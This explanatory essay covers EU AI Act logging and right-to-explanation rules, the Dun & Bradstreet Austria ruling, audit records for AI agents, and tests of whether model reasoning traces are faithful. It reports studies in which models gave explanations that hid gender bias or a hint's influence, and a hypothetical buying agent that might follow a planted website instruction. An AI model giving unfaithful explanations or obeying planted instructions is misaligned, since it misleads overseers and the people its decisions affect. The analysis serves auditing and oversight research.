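Many of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include certain safety-related products covered by Annex I and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The *provider* develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer* uses it.

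*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks, follow the system after it goes on sale and monitor its operation. The article doesn't mention the options a system considered or the scores it gave them.

It sets minimum contents for the logs of only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which works by search, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database of faces. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It need not list the other faces that came close, or how close they came. A person whom the system wrongly identified could learn from the log who verified the match, but not why the system ranked their face above the next closest one.

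The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded. A person who considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

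Two further articles specify who must keep the logs. The provider's duty is in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and the deployer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build automatic logging into the system |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
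| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, tell people when it uses an Annex III system in decisions about them, and cooperate with authorities |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the decision to an affected person who asks |

None of the three logging articles gives the affected person a right to see the logs. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so a request could arrive after the deployer has lawfully deleted the logs. The deployer would then have to produce an explanation without them.

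### When these duties apply

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems.

The amendments did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but nobody can use it yet. In *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposed amendments, the European Commission pointed out that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk and no deployer owes an explanation. The final amendments changed the proposed timetable but postponed the same part, so Article 86 should take practical effect on 2 December 2027.

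The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. On that wording, a private lender that kept using an unchanged credit-scoring system might never owe an explanation under Article 86.

### The credit score in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

People in the EU already have a narrower right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a company makes a significant decision about someone by automated means alone, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

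A mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, arguing that trade secrets excused it from telling CK more than it already had.

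The agency had given CK a score and said that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for CK to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency provided no further information, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, and CK went to court again.

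A more serious problem by then was that the information CK had received showed a very good credit rating, while the refusal was based on an assessment that CK could not pay €10 a month. "Equal weighting" might have been an accurate explanation of the rating but irrelevant to that assessment.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. For CK to check this information, the agency would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's own.

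### Why a formula or a list of steps is not enough

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, since an explanation of some other calculation would not meet the requirement. If the two assessments of CK did differ, the agency must explain how it reached the one that led to the refusal.

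The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. According to the judgment, a company can't meet this requirement just by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining. The Court requires this because people need the information to give their view of a decision and contest it.

For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender requires a score of 600 and a customer has 570. The lender could explain that three years at the same address, instead of one, would have raised the score to 610. The customer might reply that they have lived there for four years. To check the lender's claim, someone would need the original data and the version of the formula used that day, which a good log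 would contain.

The Court did not give CK a general right to everything on the expert's list. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets normally justify refusing a request is therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Review by an authority seems sensible, because the authority can examine the full calculation while the person receives a short explanation. But the person may have to trust the authority that the explanation matches the calculation.

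An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right and the new one covers only high-risk systems. However, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output, whereas the GDPR right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing.

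### What an audit record can establish

A log can be valuable even if it doesn't explain how a system chose. An investigator looking into a suspicious payment first needs to know whether it happened, who authorised it and whether anyone has since altered the record. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, designs audit evidence to answer these questions and distinguishes it from ordinary logs. Programmers write ordinary logs mainly to find faults, and each part of a program may record whatever its programmer thought useful. Audit evidence has a fixed format, covers every decision and reveals tampering.

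In Tallam's design, an agent must get permission for each action from a separate control system, which then writes a record:

e(a) = ⟨Π, D(a), C, R, χ, μ⟩

| Part | What it records about action a |
|---|---|
| Π | Everyone in the chain of authority, from the first person to the last agent |
| D(a) | What the control system decided, such as allowing, changing or pausing the action |
| C | The policy clauses behind that decision |
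| R | Whether the network, identity, device and data controls carried it out |
| χ | Identifiers that link the record to related ones |
| μ | A cryptographic seal that reveals later changes |

Agents can pass work to other agents, so the chain of authority matters. An agent may do only what everyone in its chain may do, so its authority is the intersection K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ, where each K is the set of permissions at one link. Each party signs the permissions it passes on, and an agent can't expand its own without being noticed.

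Even when some records are missing, an auditor should be able to use such records to set an outer limit on what the agents did, and narrow it as more arrive. The seal would also help with disputes like the one over Deep Blue's logs, provided the system applied it at the time, but it can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

Tallam writes that an auditor can reproduce a decision from the recorded chain of authority, action and policy clauses. But the control system also uses the session's history. For example, it may stop an agent from messaging someone outside the company because the agent read a confidential file earlier. The six parts don't include that history, so the auditor would have to rebuild it from linked records. In Tallam's tests of the core software, the limits on authority and the reconstruction of evidence worked in every trial, but Tallam has not yet tested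 the full system with live agents.

The policy clauses explain why the control system allowed an action, but not why the agent tried to take it. Tallam states that the design governs what agents do, not how models behave.

### Who opened a patient's record, and why

Hospital access logs had the same gap long before AI agents. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, studied the logs of the University of Michigan Health System. Each entry gave the time, the employee, the patient and a code for the action. A patient could learn from the log that a radiologist had opened their file, but usually not why, and they might not recognise the radiologist's name.

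Hospitals let many more people open a record than have a reason to, because staff change departments often and a locked file can endanger a patient. Citing the rule that allowed the access would therefore not have helped much. Asking doctors to type in a reason every time would have been a heavy burden.

Fabbri and LeFevre instead searched the rest of the hospital's database for a connection between the patient and the employee. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the system could offer the appointment as the reason Dr Dave opened Alice's file. An appointment with a colleague in Dr Dave's department could also count. Explanations of this kind covered over 94% of about 4.5 million accesses.

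These explanations are reconstructions. They show that an employee had a plausible reason to open a file, but not that the employee acted on it. Dr Dave might have opened the file out of curiosity on the day of the appointment. Explanations based on the same employee's earlier access to the file are especially weak, because an employee who snooped twice would have an explanation for the second visit.

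The method is more convincing as a way to decide where to look for misuse. It still leaves up to 270,000 of the 4.5 million accesses unexplained, but that is far fewer to check, and they should include most snooping by people with no link to the patient.

### An agent that buys from one of three suppliers

Suppose a company manager with authority to spend £10,000 asks an AI planning agent to buy 500 safety helmets for delivery within 14 days. The planning agent passes the job to a buying agent, which runs on a language model and has a limit of £9,500. The buying agent collects three quotes and writes a comparison.

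| Supplier | Quote | Delivery | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £9,200 | 10 days | 8.1 out of 10, so buy |
| B | £8,700 | 12 days | 7.4 out of 10 |
| C | £8,400 | 21 days | Too late, so rule out |

The agent orders from A. A well-designed log can prove that the agent received these three quotes before it ordered, that it spent £9,200 under the manager's authority and within its own limit, and that nobody has altered the record since. It can also prove that the agent wrote the scores, but not that it chose A because of them.

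The finance department may need nothing more. Supplier B would want to know why it lost, since it was £500 cheaper than A and could deliver in time. An explanation would have to identify what outweighed the £500 and give evidence that it did. It might take the form the Court suggested for credit profiles: A offered a three-year guarantee and B only one year, and the agent would have bought from B if the guarantees had been equal.

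The company could test that claim by changing B's guarantee and rerunning the comparison several times, if the log had kept the quotes, the instructions and the model version. If the agent still bought from A, the guarantee was probably not the deciding factor. The agent might have favoured the first supplier on the list, or followed a sentence on A's website telling AI agents to recommend A. Tallam's controls wouldn't necessarily stop such a purchase. They block a planted instruction when it requires authority the agent lacks, and this agent had authority to buy from A.

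Neither EU right is likely to help B. Buying helmets isn't an Annex III use, and the GDPR protects information about people, not companies. If an employer used a similar agent to choose one of three job applicants, the two rejected applicants could probably demand an explanation under Article 86 from December 2027. They could already ask for one under the GDPR if no person had taken part in the decision.

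## Tests that separate an explanation from a log

Testing whether the helmet agent's scores decided its order requires changing part of the process and checking whether the output changes as the trace predicts. The table of three candidates can show how such tests work and where they go wrong.

### Editing the scores

In that table, A scores 0.62, B 0.58 and C 0.31, the cut-off is 0.5, and the highest score wins. The tester makes one edit at a time, always starting from the original scores. The last column is for the alphabetical program, which ignores the scores and always returns the first name.

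| Edit | Effect under the rule | Output the rule implies | Output of the alphabetical program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower A to 0.55 | B now has the highest score | B | A |
| Raise C to 0.55 | C survives pruning, but A still leads | A | A |
| Raise C to 0.70 | C now has the highest score | C | A |

If a program returns A every time, its table was only a log.

The edit has to reach the process before the system chooses, because changing a saved score afterward can't affect the choice. For a recorded trace, the tester changes the score in memory just before the comparison. For a generated trace, the tester changes the text and lets the model continue. A reconstructed trace didn't exist when the system chose, so the tester has to change whatever the trace describes, such as a hidden state.

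These three edits don't test the cut-off, because a program that took the highest score without pruning would give the same three outputs. To test it, the tester could lower the scores of both A and B to 0.30. C would then have the highest score, 0.31, and a program without pruning would return it, but one that prunes would return nothing.

### Edits that should change nothing

The obvious measure is the share of edits that produce the output the rule implies. A program that uses the scores gets three out of three. The alphabetical program gets one out of three, because one edit should leave A in place and the program returns A without using the scores.

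More edits of that kind would raise its score further. If the tester moved one score at a time by no more than 0.03, A would always have the highest score, and the alphabetical program would score 100%. Larger random edits make a better test, but still a lenient one. Suppose the tester picks a candidate at random and gives it a random score between 0 and 1. The output should change if A falls below 0.58, or if B or C rises above 0.62, which happens in (0.58 + 0.38 + 0.38) / 3 = 45% of cases. The alphabetical program would therefore score 55%.

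A program that never reacts to edits scores exactly the share of edits that should change nothing, so the tester should report results separately for edits that should change the output and edits that shouldn't. Here the alphabetical program fails both edits that should change the output and passes the one that shouldn't.

Edits that should not change the output are also useful, because they expose programs that change it after any edit. A language model might take any increase in C's score as a hint to choose C. It would pass when C rises to 0.70 but fail when C rises to 0.55, which should not change the choice.

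### Replaying, deleting and substituting

In a replay, the tester runs the process again with the same input, settings and random draws, and checks whether the same table and output appear. If they don't, the record has left something out or the system has changed. But a successful replay provides little evidence of what caused the output, since the alphabetical program would reproduce its useless table perfectly. Exact replay can also be impossible with a model that runs on someone else's servers. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* reports that some responses differed between requests even though the models were set to choose the most probable word every time, which should remove randomness.

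Deleting a candidate tests whether the output depended on it. If the tester deletes only A, the rule implies that the output will be B. The alphabetical program also returns B, so this test doesn't distinguish the two programs. Deleting both A and B does, because the rule then implies no output, while the alphabetical program returns C.

The tester can also replace the whole table with one from an unrelated run, in which candidate E wins. A program that reads the table should now return E. Puduppully and colleagues give an example of a trace that contributes nothing to the answer. They gave a problem whose answer was 11 to a model trained on traces from other problems. It wrote a trace about canned peas and canned broth in which every quantity was 0, and then answered 11.

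An unchanged answer is harder to interpret with reasoning models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) replaced one step of a model's reasoning with the opening of a chain of reasoning about something else. They did this at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the reasoning, and let the model continue eight times from each. The nine models usually still reached the right answer.

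That doesn't show that the original reasoning was only a log, since the models, like Khanzadeh's agent, could notice the problem and recover. Some kinds of disruption lengthened the reasoning by more than 200%, so the models were evidently doing extra work. Von Recum and colleagues were measuring how well models recover, and the result is good by that measure. Someone testing whether the answer depends on the original reasoning would have to read what the model wrote after the edit, or make it answer before it could repair the damage.

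### Changing the input

The scores in a table can determine the output without showing what determined the scores, but changing the input can reveal this. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse. They then swapped only the candidates' genders.

| | Original question | Genders swapped |
|---|---|---|
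| Chose the 54-year-old, described as intelligent and compassionate | 26% (man) | 70% (woman) |
| Chose the 26-year-old, described as helpful and good at solving problems | 74% (woman) | 30% (man) |
| Explanations that cited traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations that cited age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations that cited gender | 0% | 0% |

If gender had made no difference, the model would have kept choosing the 26-year-old about 74% of the time. Instead, it still preferred the woman, and its stated reasons changed to match. One explanation gave the younger woman's problem-solving skills as the reason for choosing her. After the swap, another gave the older woman's age and experience. Each would have seemed reasonable to someone who saw only one version of the question.

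This illustration used a single question and an old model. The paper's general method has a second language model change one concept at a time, such as the candidates' ages, across a whole set of questions. The method then measures how much each concept affects the answers and how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two measurements. A correlation for one question is unreliable because most questions contain only a few concepts, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across questions. In a test of social bias, they found that explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of the models' safety measures. On medical questions, they found misleading claims about which evidence had affected the answer.

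A trace of scored job applicants could pass every test that edits a score, because the program would return the applicant with the highest score. But the trace would not show whether gender had affected the scores. To detect that, the tester has to change the application and run the scorer again.

### Explanations that mention everything

A simple version of the input test inserts a word into the question. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the new word, the explanation fails. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, point out that an explanation can easily get a perfect score by repeating the entire question, because it then mentions every word, whether or not the word affected the answer.

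They instead measure the correlation between whether the inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. In an invented example, 10 of 100 inserted words changed the answer.

| Explanation | Words mentioned out of the 10 that mattered | Words mentioned out of the 90 that didn't | Score on the simple test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the whole question | 10 | 90 | 100% | None |
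| Selects some words | 6 | 9 | 60% | 0.42 |

A reader learns something about what mattered from the selective explanation and nothing from the repetition, but the simple test ranks the repetition higher. The correlation also deals with the earlier problem of score edits that should change nothing. If a program always returns A, its output never changes, so there is nothing to correlate.

Siegel and colleagues applied the measure to 62 models, and larger models generally scored higher. The comparison between models trained to follow instructions and models imitating human explanations was less clear, because much of the difference came from how wordy the explanations were. A wordier explanation mentions more of the influential words but also more irrelevant ones. The simple test doesn't penalize irrelevant words, so it favors longer explanations.

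### Exchanging internal states between runs

In *activation patching*, a researcher copies part of a model's internal state from one run to another instead of changing the text. Suppose a language model processes the small table twice, once with C at 0.31 and once with C at 0.70. The researcher copies the hidden state at C's score from the second run into the first. If the model now returns C, the choice depended on information in that state. Jacopin's test of rhyme planning used this kind of exchange.

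Where the state is copied from matters, because a state from just before the answer may already contain the decision. Copying it would then change the output even if the model had never used the table.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues ran a similar exchange with written reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they took a response that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied the opening of its reasoning into a run without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times.

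The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the reasoning. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The answer therefore depended on the text, which the hint had influenced, but nobody reading the text could have learned that there had been a hint. A trace can thus pass a test of dependence and still omit the reason a reader most needs.

### Whether readers can predict new outputs

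If a trace explains a decision, it should help a reader predict what the system will do next. A reader who has the small table should expect B when A's score falls to 0.55. If the program uses the scores, that reader will predict better than someone who knows only that the program returned A, but with the alphabetical program the table will lead the reader to the wrong prediction.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this idea to test 18 language models. A model might judge whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. Other language models, acting as readers, then predicted its answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

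(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If readers' prediction accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the explanation has closed 4 / 20, or 20%, of the gap to perfect prediction. In the study, explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer.

However, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

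The readers here were programs, but people can take the same test. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a before-and-after experiment with human users and language models. The test is practical because it measures how well users can predict a model's behavior, which is something they want to do. But an explanation that names the wrong cause can also score well. If a model relied on cholesterol but its explanation named age, readers would still make good predictions for patients whose cholesterol had risen with age.

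### CHIVE and the tools that read activations

Anthropic's CHIVE project used reader prediction to evaluate interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something people can read. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) first needed many examples of odd behaviour whose causes they could check. Their system collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, picks out something unexpected, and has an AI agent run 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and measuring the effect.

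One investigation concerned a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, the language model Gemma-3-27B said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the names had evidently misled the model.

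The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools up to five times. One tool answers questions about a model's activations, another describes them in sentences, and the third breaks them into features.

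None of the tools improved the reader's predictions. This held for two target models and for readers from three companies, and an automated overnight search for better ways to use the tools didn't change it. The tools did influence the reader's answers, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their output usually described the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the reader could already see in the conversation, but almost never connected the two. For claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the sentence-writing tool's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

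This is a warning for anyone reconstructing a trace from hidden states, because finding "A", "0.62" and "highest" in a model's activations doesn't show that the score led to the choice. The study let readers look at activations but not change them, because changing them would have come too close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't count against activation patching.

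The behaviour was also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Anthropic uses tools like these on harder cases, for example to judge whether a model knew that it was concealing something. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are valuable there, because no other method gives evidence about such states. But they recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive, and recording what a reader could have learned from the conversation alone. That comparison takes little effort, but most published case studies don't include it.

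### Unnatural edits and backup causes

A trace can fail a test because of how it was edited. Suppose a model has written "C: far too expensive, 0.31" and a tester changes the number to 0.70. The score now contradicts the words, and the model may discount the score and rely on the words. If so, its failure to choose C would show only that it had detected the contradiction.

In the blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues studied, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no effect on the reasoning around them, compared with 11.4% of sentences that the model might have written there. Edits to the input can also be unnatural. Siegel and colleagues inserted random words into sentences and found most of the results so unnatural that they kept only the best 5%. Mayne and colleagues report that an automatic editing method produced medically inconsistent breast cancer patient records, so they used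 real records that differed from the original in at most two features.

Backup causes can also make an edit test misleading, even when the edits are perfectly natural. Suppose the program keeps a spare copy of its scores and repairs any entry that doesn't match. If the tester lowers A's score from 0.62 to 0.55, the program restores it and A wins again. The tester could wrongly conclude that the score had no influence, when in fact it decided the output. To detect that influence, the tester would have to change both copies.

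When a step is removed from a language model's reasoning, the model can often rebuild it from the question and the earlier reasoning. *Thought Anchors* calls such a step overdetermined. Comparing results with and without the step then shows little about its effect, because nearly every run contains it in some form. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared.

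### Scoring only the right answers

Researchers sometimes test faithfulness only on problems that the model solved. This excludes wrong answers, which may come from confused reasoning that nobody could explain, but it also changes the result. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, published in October 2026, measures the size of this effect with the arithmetic test described earlier, which alters one intermediate value.

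In the main run, the language model GLM-5.3 solved 51.5% of 1,000 original problems. After the change, it gave the answer that should follow in 50.7% of all cases, and in 58.1% of the cases where its original answer had been right. Counting only the latter cases therefore made the model look 7.4 points more faithful.

The size of the gap has an exact formula. Let r be 1 when the original answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let f be 1 when the model follows the change and 0 otherwise. Then

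gap = Cov(f, r) / P(r = 1),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. The gap disappears if following the change has nothing to do with being right, or if the model gets everything right. In practice, easy problems are easier both to solve and to follow. The number of operations in a problem accounted for about 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the paper leaves the rest unexplained. Three other models that made mistakes had gaps of between 1.6 and 6.0 points, but only one of these was clearly larger than chance.

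The protocol presents the changed problem as a separate task, so a model that makes an ordinary arithmetic mistake is wrongly counted as failing to follow the change. Some of what the paper calls faithfulness is therefore skill, which may be another reason it correlates with correct answers. The advice to score every response is still sound.

### When nobody knows the true reason

We can rarely check a test of faithfulness against a known correct result, because nobody knows the true reason for a language model's answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore calls the existing measures proxies.

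Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create cases where the reason for a model's answer was known. They changed which facts the model treated as true, mostly by putting false ones in the prompt. One version treated Berlin as the capital of France, and another treated London as the capital. Both should say no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. A good test should therefore rate the explanation that mentions Berlin higher for the first version and the one that mentions London higher for the second.

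Zaman and Srivastava used seven tests to choose between two explanations on four kinds of task, and all seven often did no better than guessing. The researchers wrote most of the explanations themselves to match the false facts, so unnatural text may have hurt some tests' results. Even so, a company shouldn't rely on a test that can't reliably choose between only two explanations when deciding whether to trust a model's reasoning.

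*SIFT* shows that a better detector, meaning a program that judges whether reasoning is faithful, can't solve the whole problem. Suppose the written reasoning produces the answer in one model and is a by-product in another, but both models respond identically to every change the tester can make. A detector that uses only those responses must give the same verdict on both. In the small table, for example, the first three edits couldn't distinguish the program that prunes from the one that doesn't, but a new edit to A and B could. To tell the two models apart, the tester needs to find a change to which they respond differently, or look inside them.

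*SIFT* also trained each detector four times from different random starting points and found that the verdicts often varied. It attributes more than 80% of the detectors' instability to these starting points, but its own table supports that figure for only one of the six detectors. For the others, the share was about 30%, which is still enough to make a single verdict unreliable. *SIFT*'s own detector was steadier, partly because it gave no verdict on 51% of the traces, and averaging several copies of a simpler detector worked about as well.

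Recorded traces make it easier to check a test. A developer can write one program that chooses candidates by their recorded scores and another that chooses them alphabetically, then see whether the test distinguishes them. A test that fails on programs whose workings are known shouldn't be trusted on a language model.

### Ruling out rival accounts

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) bases its argument on the fact that evidence can fit both an explanation and a less flattering account. The paper is about language models that predict people's choices and give reasons for them, but the argument also applies to search traces. A system might predict a choice accurately from patterns in the data, then add convincing reasons that may have nothing to do with the choice.

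Wang therefore asks anyone who claims to have an explanation to state exactly what it is meant to explain and to name weaker accounts that could also fit the evidence. The next step is to find evidence that distinguishes the accounts, and to claim no more than that evidence covers.

For the small table, one alternative to the score-based explanation is that the program chose A alphabetically. The original output fits both explanations, as does the output after deleting A, but lowering A's score to 0.55 distinguishes them. Another alternative is harder to rule out: the scorer compared the candidates, chose A and then wrote scores to match. Every score edit fits this explanation too, because the program does use the scores. The tester could instead give the scorer each candidate separately. If A's score depends on which other candidates are present, the scorer wasn't rating each candidate only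 on its merits.

Wang discusses several replies. The most practical is that explanation is a form of communication, so reasons that help someone understand, challenge or act on a decision are good enough for that purpose. Wang accepts this for reasons addressed to users, but not as grounds for a scientific claim about causes. Another reply is that people also often make up accounts of their own choices afterwards, but psychologists don't take those accounts on trust either.

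The weaker standard seems right when the user can judge the output separately. A manager deciding whether to keep the helmet order needs good reasons for buying from supplier A, and it hardly matters whether the agent used them. But supplier B needs the agent's actual reason for choosing A to know whether a longer guarantee would have won the order, and anyone who will let the agent place the next order unsupervised needs it too.

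### What each test can show

In this table, "passing" means that the result came out as a faithful trace would predict.

| Test | What passing shows | What could pass without being faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Editing scores | The output follows the scores as the selection rule implies | A scorer that settled on A first and wrote the scores to match |
| Replaying the run | The record contains enough to reproduce the result | The alphabetical program, which writes the same unused scores each time |
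| Deleting a candidate | The output depended on that candidate being available | The alphabetical program, which also returns B when A is gone |
| Changing the input | The factors that affect the output are the ones the explanation names | An explanation that names everything, if the test penalises only omissions |
| Substituting an unrelated trace | The output needed something in the original trace | A model that any strange text would throw off course |
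| Exchanging internal states | The copied state carries information that affects the output | A state copied after the choice, which contains only the answer |
| Asking readers to predict new outputs | The trace tells readers something useful about the system's behaviour | A trace that cites something that usually accompanies the real cause |
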